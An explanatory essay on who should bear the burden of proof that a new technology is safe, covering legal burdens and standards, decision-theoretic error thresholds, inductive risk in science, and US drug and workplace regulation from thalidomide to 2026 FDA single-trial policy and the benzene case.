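# Who must prove that a new technology is safe: burdens of proof and risk assessment before deployment

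## What a burden of proof is

A burden of proof is a duty to supply evidence for a claim, and whoever has the duty loses if the evidence falls short. Courts have worked out the idea in the most detail, because a judge has to decide a case even when nobody can establish what happened. Regulators face the same difficulty when a company wants to sell a new drug, pesticide or food ingredient. People have little experience of using the product, and the studies are often too few or too small to settle whether it is safe, but regulators must still decide whether the public may use it in the meantime. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), an essay on the work of the scholar Richard Gaskins, treats legal burdens of proof as rules that make up for missing information. Drug, chemical and workplace laws contain such rules, and legislators are now debating which ones to write for advanced artificial intelligence.

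### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

Lawyers have used "burden of proof" for two duties, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2005) distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast*, writing for the US Supreme Court. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a court to consider a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever has it loses when the evidence is closely balanced.

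Suppose a tenant sues her landlord, claiming that a leaking boiler made her ill. If she brings no evidence of a leak, she has failed to meet the burden of production, and the judge can end the case without the landlord calling any witnesses. If she brings an engineer's report, the case goes on and the landlord has good reason to answer it. At the end, the judge weighs all the evidence and must find against the tenant if still unconvinced, because she has the burden of persuasion throughout. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has both burdens for every element of the crime, so a defendant who says nothing can still be acquitted.

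The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. In civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", or a probability above 0.5. In criminal cases it is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts refuse to put a number on that, though scholars often assume 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for special cases. The high criminal standard is usually justified by the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In an ordinary claim for money, by contrast, wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly sending the claimant away. Decision theorists have turned this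 comparison of errors into a formula for the threshold.

The burden of proof lets a court decide against the party that bears it when that party has not proved its case. The UK Supreme Court judge Lord Leggatt, in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023), argues that this is its main use, rather than breaking ties when the probabilities are exactly fifty-fifty. His example is the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in the Mediterranean in near-perfect weather after water flooded its engine room. Its owners, claiming on their insurance, blamed a collision with a submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge thought the submarine very improbable but found for the owners, having all but ruled out the insurers' account. The House of Lords reversed the decision because the judge had overlooked the option of finding that the owners had not proved their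 case.

On Leggatt's account, the standard of proof concerns how far the evidence favours a conclusion, while the burden of proof applies when the evidence is too thin to support any conclusion. Suppose a blue bus runs someone down, and the only evidence against the defendant company is that it operates 80 per cent of the blue buses in town. About two thirds of Leggatt's audience thought this enough to win a civil case. Leggatt and most scholars who have written on the puzzle disagree. Eighty per cent exceeds the numerical threshold, but the court knows nothing about routes, timetables or the bus in question. Leggatt considers such gaps in the evidence rare in litigation. They are normal for a product that nobody has used before, so the burden of proof matters much more there.

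A court cannot find a disputed fact partly proved. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann compared the law of proof to a binary system with only the values 0 and 1: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the court remains in doubt, the party with the burden loses on that fact. Regulators have intermediate options, such as a licence for limited use, but each of these also needs a rule for what happens when there is little evidence.

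*Schaffer v. Weast* shows that who bears the burden of proof can decide a case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, rejected the education plan that a Maryland school district offered and sought repayment of private school fees. After a three-day hearing with ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits, the administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. In 2005 the Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, and they lost.

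### The default outcome

Two countries might both require the maker of a new product to send a safety file to a regulator. In the first, the maker may start selling after 90 days unless the regulator objects. In the second, which requires pre-market approval, the maker may not sell until the regulator agrees. Officials in both countries could truthfully say that their law puts the burden on the maker. But if the regulator is short of staff and nobody opens the file, the product goes on sale on day 91 in the first country and stays off the market in the second.

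Who bears which burden depends on what happens by default when the evidence is inconclusive or the regulator does not act. If the default is approval, the maker in effect has only a burden of production, and a regulator that wants to stop the sale has the burden of persuasion. The maker has both burdens if the default is refusal.

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the law professor Louis Kaplow contrasts two everyday defaults. The state withholds permission to drive until it has licensed the driver, whereas people are free to go about their lives unless a court commits them to an institution. In Kaplow's model the default does not matter, but only because a tribunal decides every case on the strength of the evidence. When an agency has a backlog, the default does matter, because it governs the cases the agency has not yet decided.

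A burden of proof rule specifies who must show something, what they must show, how strong the proof must be, and what happens if nobody provides it. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, or the defendant is acquitted. A rule imposes a developer's burden if the maker or seller of a technology must show that it is safe enough, and an objector's burden if the state, a victim or a critic must show that it is dangerous.

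What the party with the burden of proof must show often depends on the difference between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will do so in actual use, combined with how bad the harm would be. Bleach is a hazard wherever it is kept, but it poses little risk in a locked cupboard. A laboratory test may be enough to reveal a hazard, but estimating risk also requires facts about doses, habits and the number of people exposed.

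### Grounds for placing the burden

Any rule will sometimes allow something that turns out to be harmful (a missed danger) or block or restrict something that was safe (a false alarm). People often decide who should bear the burden of proof by asking which mistake is worse. If a missed danger would kill people and a false alarm would only delay a convenience, whoever wants to go ahead should have to show that the technology is safe.

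Lawyers recognise several other grounds for placing the burden. Carolina Academic Press's *§ 4.02 Allocation of Burdens* (2018), from an American evidence textbook, lists policy, possession of evidence and probabilities, with convenience as a possible addition. Possession of evidence favours putting the burden on the developer, since the company that designed and tested a product can usually find out most cheaply whether it is safe. Another ground, departure from the status quo, underlies the ordinary civil rule. An article from the State Bar of Michigan explains that plaintiffs generally have to prove the facts because they disturb the existing order by suing. Who gains also matters. A company that profits from a product while strangers bear the harm has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than a mountaineer who risks only their own injury. The legal scholar Bruce Hay, in *Allocating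 the Burden of Proof* (1997), instead proposes a single economic test, which places the burden where the combined costs of handling disputes and of wrong outcomes are lowest.

These grounds can point to opposite parties. In the Schaffer case the parents were asking for a change, but the school district had the records, the experts and long experience of similar children. O'Connor kept the burden on the parents. She noted that the law addressed their lack of access by entitling them to see the records and to obtain an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the district's own. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have put the burden on the district, which had proposed the plan and had a legal duty to provide a suitable one. The status quo was also debatable, since the district's plan was itself new. The same ambiguity affects any new product, because the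 status quo can mean a world without the product or one in which people may sell what they like until someone finds a reason to stop them.

The party with the best access to evidence may also have a motive to hide it. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008), the philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury compare used cars with income tax. The seller of a car knows far more about it than the buyer, yet the traditional rule leaves the buyer to discover the faults, because the seller has a motive to hide them. Tax authorities instead make taxpayers prove their income, because taxpayers keep the records. Dare and Kingsbury defend both rules as ways of getting at the truth. However, their defence of the car rule depends on the buyer being able to inspect the car. A shopper cannot test a preservative, and a maker who knows most about a product may also have the most to lose by disclosing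 what it knows.

### Arguing, believing and permitting

According to a popular maxim, whoever asserts something must prove it. Dare and Kingsbury test this on a householder who lends a ladder to a handyman and assures him that it is safe. The maxim puts the burden of proof on the householder, which seems right, but Dare and Kingsbury attribute that burden to the danger of a fall, not to the householder's assertion.

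A small change to the story supports them. If the householder says nothing and the handyman remarks that the ladder looks dangerous, the handyman is now the one asserting, so by the maxim he must prove the danger or climb. But the ladder, the evidence and the possible fall have not changed. "It is safe" and "it is dangerous" are both assertions, and each denies the other, so a rule that depends on who spoke first gives no reason to require proof of one rather than the other.

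The maxim works better as etiquette for debate. Someone who makes a contested claim should offer reasons, and after either side gives a good reply, the other should respond. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (2012), Imran Aijaz, Jonathan McKeown-Green and Aness Webster call this duty to provide reasons a "dialectical" burden. They distinguish it from an "attitudinal" burden, the duty to have enough evidence for whatever view one holds. When the only aim is to find the truth, the attitudinal burden is even. Evidence that raises the probability that a ladder is safe lowers the probability that it is unsafe by the same amount, so both beliefs should meet the same standard, and a neutral person with almost no evidence should hold neither.

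Deciding what to do differs from deciding what to believe. The handyman should stay off a ladder that hasn't been shown to be safe, but he need not believe that it is unsafe. Aijaz and colleagues explain the uneven burden by the unequal stakes, since he would climb to clean a gutter but could lose his life. When the stakes are equal, neither option needs stronger evidence. For example, a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road needs no more evidence to turn left than to turn right. The presumption of innocence also concerns action rather than belief. Dare and Kingsbury describe it as a requirement to act as if the accused were innocent, without taking a view on whether they are.

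Confusing what to believe with how to act can do damage in science. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium. Doctors held that excess acid was the cause, and many treated that theory as correct until someone overwhelmingly refuted it. The US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the burden of proof was misplaced, because doctors should not have presumed the acid theory true when judging what caused ulcers. They concede that the choice of treatment was less clear. Existing drugs healed most patients with few side effects, so a doctor could reasonably ask for strong evidence before prescribing something else.

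A burden in regulation belongs with the ladder. It settles who loses if nobody shows anything, and it leaves open what anyone should believe.

### One additive under four rules

Suppose a company invents a bread preservative, and three small studies have tested it. In the first, 2 of 20 rats that ate the preservative developed liver damage, compared with 1 of 20 that did not eat it. In the second, a very high dose damaged liver cells in a dish. In the third, 4 of 30 volunteers who ate the preservative for a month had raised liver enzymes, compared with 2 of 30 who ate ordinary bread. The differences in the rats and volunteers are small enough to arise easily by chance, but studies with so few subjects could just as easily miss a real effect. Here is what happens under four invented rules.

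| Rule | Who must show what | How strongly | If nobody shows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The maker: that the additive is safe at normal doses | Well above "more likely than not" | No sale | It never reaches the shops |
| Notice before sale | The maker: only the studies it has. The regulator: that the additive is dangerous at normal doses | More likely than not, for the regulator | Once the maker has filed, sale begins after 90 days | It goes on sale on day 91 |
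| Free sale | The regulator: that the additive is dangerous at normal doses | More likely than not | Sale continues | It goes on sale at once and stays there |
| Free sale until challenge | A critic: that there is a hazard. The maker: that the additive is safe at normal doses | Some credible evidence from the critic, then "more likely than not" from the maker | Sale continues without a challenge and stops if the maker cannot answer one | It goes on sale, then comes off the shelves |

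The last rule splits the two burdens between the critic and the maker. The cell study meets the critic's burden of production because it is credible evidence of a hazard. The maker then has the burden of persuasion and cannot meet it with studies this small. If the rule had required the critic to show a risk at the doses people eat, the cell study would not have been enough and the bread would have stayed on sale.

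A neutral reader of the three studies should be equally unsure whether the additive is safe under all four rules. Approval before sale and the successful challenge have each produced a false alarm if the additive is harmless, and the other two rules have each produced a missed danger if it harms the liver.

The rules also affect whether anyone runs a fourth study. Ginsburg noted in her dissent from O'Connor's opinion that the school district designed a suitable plan for Brian Schaffer only after a court had given it the burden of persuasion. A maker that needs approval has a similar reason to pay for a larger trial. A maker that can already sell without approval has little to gain from further study, so the trial is left to a regulator or critic with the money to run it.

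## The cost of allowing something dangerous and of blocking something safe

Anyone who places a burden of proof by asking which mistake is worse can put the comparison into numbers. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it is dangerous, while blocking it brings neither. If the probability of danger is p, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. That is above zero only when

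p < B/(B + L).

If the loss from allowing a dangerous technology would be 99 times the benefit of allowing a safe one, the highest acceptable probability of danger is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. The decision-maker must therefore be at least 99 per cent sure that the technology is safe. If the loss and the benefit are equal, the limit is 50 per cent, which matches the civil standard of "more likely than not". For a criminal trial, Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives a standard for proving guilt of 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

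The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrated this kind of reasoning with a skater who thinks the ice on a lake has a 20 per cent chance of breaking. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should try the ice, because the risk is below the 50 per cent limit that equal stakes imply. The limit depends only on the ratio of the stakes, so the skater need not put a money value on either.

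The limit also affects who has to look for evidence. If the limit is 1 per cent, a product that starts with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous stays off the market until someone, usually the maker, produces evidence of safety. A product that starts at 0.5 per cent goes ahead unless an objector finds evidence that raises the figure above 1 per cent.

### What a passed test is worth

The table shows how many of 10,000 new products, each with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, remain after each of a series of tests. Each test catches 80 per cent of dangerous products but wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. The figures are calculated assuming that the tests are independent and that L is 99 times B. The last column gives the net benefit if every product that has passed all the tests so far goes on sale.

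| Products on sale | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that any one is dangerous | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without testing | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | −40,000B |
| Those that pass one test | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% | −1,350B |
| Those that pass two | 20 | 7,695 | 0.3% | +5,715B |
| Those that pass three | 4 | 6,926 | 0.06% | +6,530B |
| Those that pass four | 1 | 6,233 | 0.01% | +6,154B |

One pass is enough for a limit of 2 per cent, which applies when the loss is 49 times the benefit, but a limit of 1 per cent requires two. If the loss were 999 times the benefit, the limit would be 0.1 per cent and a product would need three passes.

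Failing a test is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. In the first test, 400 dangerous products and 950 safe ones fail, so about 70 per cent of the failures are false alarms. Blocking them all is still right, because a 30 per cent chance of danger is far above the limit. But more testing eventually reduces the total gain. The fourth test removes about three dangerous products but also blocks nearly 700 safe ones.

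This assumes that the tests are independent. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, every product that passed once passes again, and the chance of danger stays at 1.2 per cent however many times the test is repeated. In practice, the two tests are more likely to share only some of their errors. Of the 100 dangerous products that pass the first test, the second must catch at least 23 to bring the chance of danger below 1 per cent, assuming it still fails a tenth of the safe ones. An independent test would catch 80. A regulator therefore needs to know how the second test differs from the first, because running the same procedure in a different laboratory may add very little.

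### Value judgments in the evidence

It would be convenient if scientists could supply p while politicians or courts settled B and L. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the work does not divide so neatly. His argument has four steps and a conclusion:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
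3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner argued that people would want to be highly confident before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would need less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and the argument now goes by that name.

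Jeffrey rejected the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the threshold will be wrong for one of them, and the strictest threshold would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user apply their own values.

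Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the strongest against his own view. He also conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

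In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas moved the dispute to an earlier stage. Even a scientist who only reports probabilities has already chosen a method, classified the data and picked a model to interpret them. Each choice can be wrong, and Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee whom an error would harm should take that harm into account when they choose.

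Her main case is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the slides of female rats' livers in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they settled the matter by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

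A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and one who calls them all cancers will make it look more dangerous than it may be. Hiding the dose from the pathologists normally spreads this bias evenly across dosed and undosed animals. It could not do so here, because the animals given higher doses had visibly poisoned livers and also had most of the borderline growths.

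The choice of model mattered even more for regulation. Some toxicologists assume that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assume that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. Countries that made the first assumption allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that made the second, such as the United States. The rat study could not settle which assumption was right, because with 50 female rats at each dose it could not detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate. In a population of a million people, a rise of that size would mean 10,000 more cases.

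Statistical conventions can assign the burden of proof. Toxicologists usually test the hypothesis that a chemical does harm, and the dioxin researchers allowed at most a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect where none existed. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, so the burden falls more heavily on whoever suspects the chemical. In a drug trial, which tests the hypothesis that the drug works, a similar limit restricts the approval of useless drugs and puts the heavier burden on the maker.

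Douglas does not think values may replace evidence, since wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. She also sees little need to weigh ethical consequences where the chance of error is tiny or an error would affect nobody outside the laboratory. Jeffrey's advice remains sound for the final report, since users have different stakes. But the p that reaches a regulator already reflects someone's choices about borderline cases, and it matters whether that person works for the maker.

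### What the 1962 drug law cost

Economists have tried to measure both kinds of mistake in the regulation of medicines. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the agency's deadline for objecting. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) counted the new drugs that contained a single compound never sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the US market from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

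Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a model to data from the years up to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. For later years it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than were actually introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

Demand for new drugs before 1962 hardly fell over four years as doctors gained experience with them. It should have dropped if companies had been misleading doctors, which suggests that the missing drugs would not have been worthless. Peltzman estimated that consumers were losing benefits of $300 million to $400 million a year, and another $50 million through weaker price competition. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how many of the earlier drugs were ineffective, the law saved $139 million of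 waste on each year's new drugs, or $56 million if doctors would have kept abandoning such drugs as quickly as before. He compared the law to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on medicines each year.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's model includes only influences on demand, so any other change after 1962 counts as an effect of the law. For example, researchers may have exhausted the easier discoveries, and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without legislation.

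Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which shared these influences but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They deliberately chose assumptions that understated the law's effect. The comparison supports Peltzman's claim that the law slowed innovation, but not his claim that it caused the entire decline.

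The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), describes Senate hearings in 1973 at which the FDA argued that the flow of important drugs had stayed steady for 22 years, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant decline. When senators pressed him to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get, he declined, as an economist, to make a case for any particular drug. The pharmacologist William Wardell did make such cases, by comparing the drugs available in Britain and America. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and in 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier denials of a lag.

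The biggest gap in Peltzman's paper is safety, which he took up in a separate study. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented or how many major advances it had delayed. The $300 million to $400 million is thus an estimate of the benefits forgone, set against the money wasted on useless drugs, and does not include the loss from another drug disaster like thalidomide.

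Seidman also explains why a regulator might not apply B/(B + L) even if it knew every number. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were too frequent to count. Patients injured by a drug can testify, but patients do not know if they would have recovered with a drug that was never sold. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore give missed dangers too much weight. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought industry pressure for approval was far stronger than any pressure against it. Both pressures can operate at once, and neither depends much on how large B and L are for patients.

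### A separate error rate for each disease

If the right standard depends on the stakes, a single standard for all drugs must be wrong for some of them. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which false-approval rate would minimise the expected harm from errors, using US data on the burden of each disease to compare the two kinds of mistake. The false-approval rate, conventionally 2.5 per cent, is the chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. Like the 20 per cent of dangerous products that passed each test in the table, it describes the test, not the probability that an approved drug is useless.

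In the 2015 working-paper version, the best rate for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, was 27.9 per cent, about eleven times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate was 1.2 per cent, about half the conventional rate. The authors made the same calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases and concluded that the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

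These figures depend on the weights that the authors gave to each disease and to the harm of taking a useless drug. If more than a quarter of ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer could pass, companies might also find it profitable to submit weaker candidates, and the share of useless drugs among those approved could rise. Still, the calculation shows that using 2.5 per cent for both cancers involves a judgment, and anyone who defends that rate has to explain why the two mistakes should have the same relative weight in each.

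The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence to give a probability that a drug works. But according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, the first design approach in the draft is still to calibrate the trial to a false-positive rate.

### Why waiting can be worth more than going ahead

The basic rule treats the choice as now or never. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice that can wait, such as whether to build on wild land. The land can't be restored once it is built on, but building can be postponed. If people will learn more in the meantime, leaving the land alone has extra value because they can act on what they learn. This holds even for someone indifferent to risk.

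Suppose a product has a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous and L is again 99 times B. The risk is below the 1 per cent limit, and selling the product now has an expected value of 0.5B. Suppose also that the benefit would arrive evenly over ten years, and that a one-year study would show for certain whether the product is dangerous. Waiting for the study gives up a tenth of the benefit but avoids the whole loss, for an expected value of about 0.9B. The maker should therefore wait, even though the product passes the basic test.

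The answer changes if the company can withdraw the product and doing so stops the loss. Suppose the loss also builds up evenly over ten years. Selling while the study runs then risks only a tenth of L and has an expected value of about 0.95B, slightly better than waiting. So a product that its maker can recall needs less evidence in advance than one that will spread or persist after sales stop.

Waiting has no such value if nothing is learned in the meantime, for instance because the danger appears only in widespread use and nobody is running a study. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient with pancreatic cancer may not live to benefit from a drug approved next year. This is one reason Arrow and Fisher's argument favours caution more clearly for wild land than for medicines.

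### Unknown probabilities, other people's losses and unlimited losses

The examples so far began with a known probability of danger. For a new technology, people's estimates of that probability may differ by a factor of ten or more, and testing does not remove the disagreement. If the products in the table had started with a 20 per cent chance of danger instead of 5 per cent, two passes would have left a 1.2 per cent chance, which is over the limit. People can also measure the test's 80 per cent success rate only by trying the test on products already known to be dangerous, and there may be none for a new kind of technology.

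One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule, called minimax. If L is 99 times B, minimax requires blocking the product whatever the tests show, because the worst result of selling it is always worse than the worst result of blocking it. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism, equivalent to assuming the probabilities least favourable to us. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes wise but knew of no account of when. Without one, a decision-maker facing estimates from 0.1 to 5 per cent cannot calculate which to use, and whoever bears the burden of persuasion will lose.

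The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose a company keeps 40 per cent of the benefit as profit and would pay for only 1 per cent of the loss, because victims could not trace their injuries to it or it would go bankrupt. If L is 99 times B, the company's own limit is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.99), or about 29 per cent, while the limit for everyone together is 1 per cent. This difference is a reason not to let the company decide alone.

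Counting everyone's losses corrects the company's calculation but does not make the outcome fair. As Douglas notes, overly strict dioxin rules impose costs on industry and overly lax ones damage public health. People living near a paper mill could reasonably object to a decision whose total benefits exceed its losses if the losses fall on them. A regulator could count their losses more heavily, but B/(B + L) does not determine how much weight to give them.

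The rule is also harder to satisfy when the possible loss is very large. If L is a million times B, the limit is about one in a million, and a product with a 5 per cent initial chance of being dangerous would need to pass eight independent tests, which would wrongly block 57 per cent of safe products. This assumes that tests can detect every danger. If 1 per cent of the dangerous products had a defect that no test could reveal, 5 of the original 10,000 products would pass any number of tests, and testing could never reduce the risk to the limit. As L grows without bound, the limit falls to zero, and the rule blocks anything that has any chance of causing the loss.

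The same arithmetic can justify recklessness when the speculative stakes are benefits. Jeffrey found this pattern in Pascal's wager on God and in Socrates' case for seeking knowledge that may be unobtainable. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort, Socrates' search is worthwhile even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A developer who expects a technology to prevent some enormous catastrophe can reason the same way. If going ahead and holding back both carry some chance of an unlimited loss, both expected values are infinitely bad, and comparing them can't show which choice is better.

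## Where drug, chemical and workplace law puts the burden

Legislators usually decide who must prove what in a safety law without calculating B/(B + L), and often soon after a disaster. The wording of a deadline can matter as much as the standard of safety, as American drug law shows most clearly. In 1962 Congress hardly changed the test for safety, but it ended the rule that a new drug could go on sale if officials did not object by a deadline.

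### Drugs before and after thalidomide

The U.S. Congress (1938) barred companies from selling a new drug until they had filed an application containing their safety studies. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government postponed that date, to no later than 180 days after filing. Officials who reviewed the application in time had to refuse it if the tests were inadequate, the results did not show that the drug was safe, or there was too little information to decide. The maker therefore had the burden of persuasion if an official reviewed the application, but only a burden of production if nobody did.

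Once the drug was on sale, the burden moved to the government, which could suspend an application on safety grounds only if it found that new experience or new tests showed the drug to be unsafe. Inconclusive evidence that could keep a drug off the market on day 59 could therefore be too weak to remove it on day 61.

The William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA under these rules to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Oldham Kelsey, the official handling the application, distrusted the company's safety data. According to Global Health NOW, she kept asking for more, and the company withdrew its application once the link to birth defects was clear. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. The FDA never approved it, but about 20,000 American patients took it in an unregulated clinical trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response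 to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. An FDA history, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, puts the number of linked birth defects in the United States at 17.

The 1938 law kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but only because an official objected in time. It did little to protect patients who received the drug before any decision on whether it could be sold. The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) addressed both problems. A company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The FDA could also require animal tests before human trials, and researchers had to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

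Congress copied the old safety grounds for refusal almost word for word and added a duty to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. This means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Congress also kept the burden of proof from shifting to the FDA after approval. The agency could now withdraw a drug if new evidence meant that its safety was no longer shown, without having to prove it unsafe. The slowdown in new drugs that Peltzman measured followed all these changes, so his figures cannot separate the effect of the new default from that of the effectiveness requirement.

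For decades the FDA usually read "substantial evidence" as two successful trials. Since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related disease or knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that this would become the norm. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad one of its senior officials. A pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million. They calculated that of every 10,000 ineffective drugs, 250 would pass one trial and 6 would pass two. But they argued that the second trial matters most when companies test substances with little biological promise, and that companies now know much more about the drugs they test.

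The argument depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in trials that detect 90 per cent of the effective ones. If 300 are effective, a single trial of each passes 270 of them and about 18 ineffective drugs, so 6 per cent of the drugs that pass are ineffective. If only 50 are effective, 45 of them pass along with 24 ineffective drugs, and the share rises to 35 per cent. Requiring drugs to pass a second independent trial would reduce it to about 1 per cent. The FDA accepted this point in draft guidance in June 2026, warning that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work.

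The FDA's revised draft guidance does not change the statute, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that it may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. In practice, the agency had already moved far toward accepting a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

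*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that Prasad and Makary cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. Prasad and Makary thought the change mattered because institutions tend to stay with the default. If they are right, reviewers will ask for a second trial less often, even though they still can.

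### Benzene and the duty to show a significant risk

Employers need no permission to use a hazardous substance at work, and exposure is lawful until the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets a limit. In the 1970s, OSHA tried to reverse that default for substances that cause cancer. It presumed that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, and cut the permitted concentration in air from 10 parts per million to 1.

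Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. Researchers had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers at two Ohio factories, but their interim report wrongly put exposures there at 15 parts per million or less. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA was unwilling to rely on that figure, replying that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely and that without a safe level it had to choose the most protective limit.

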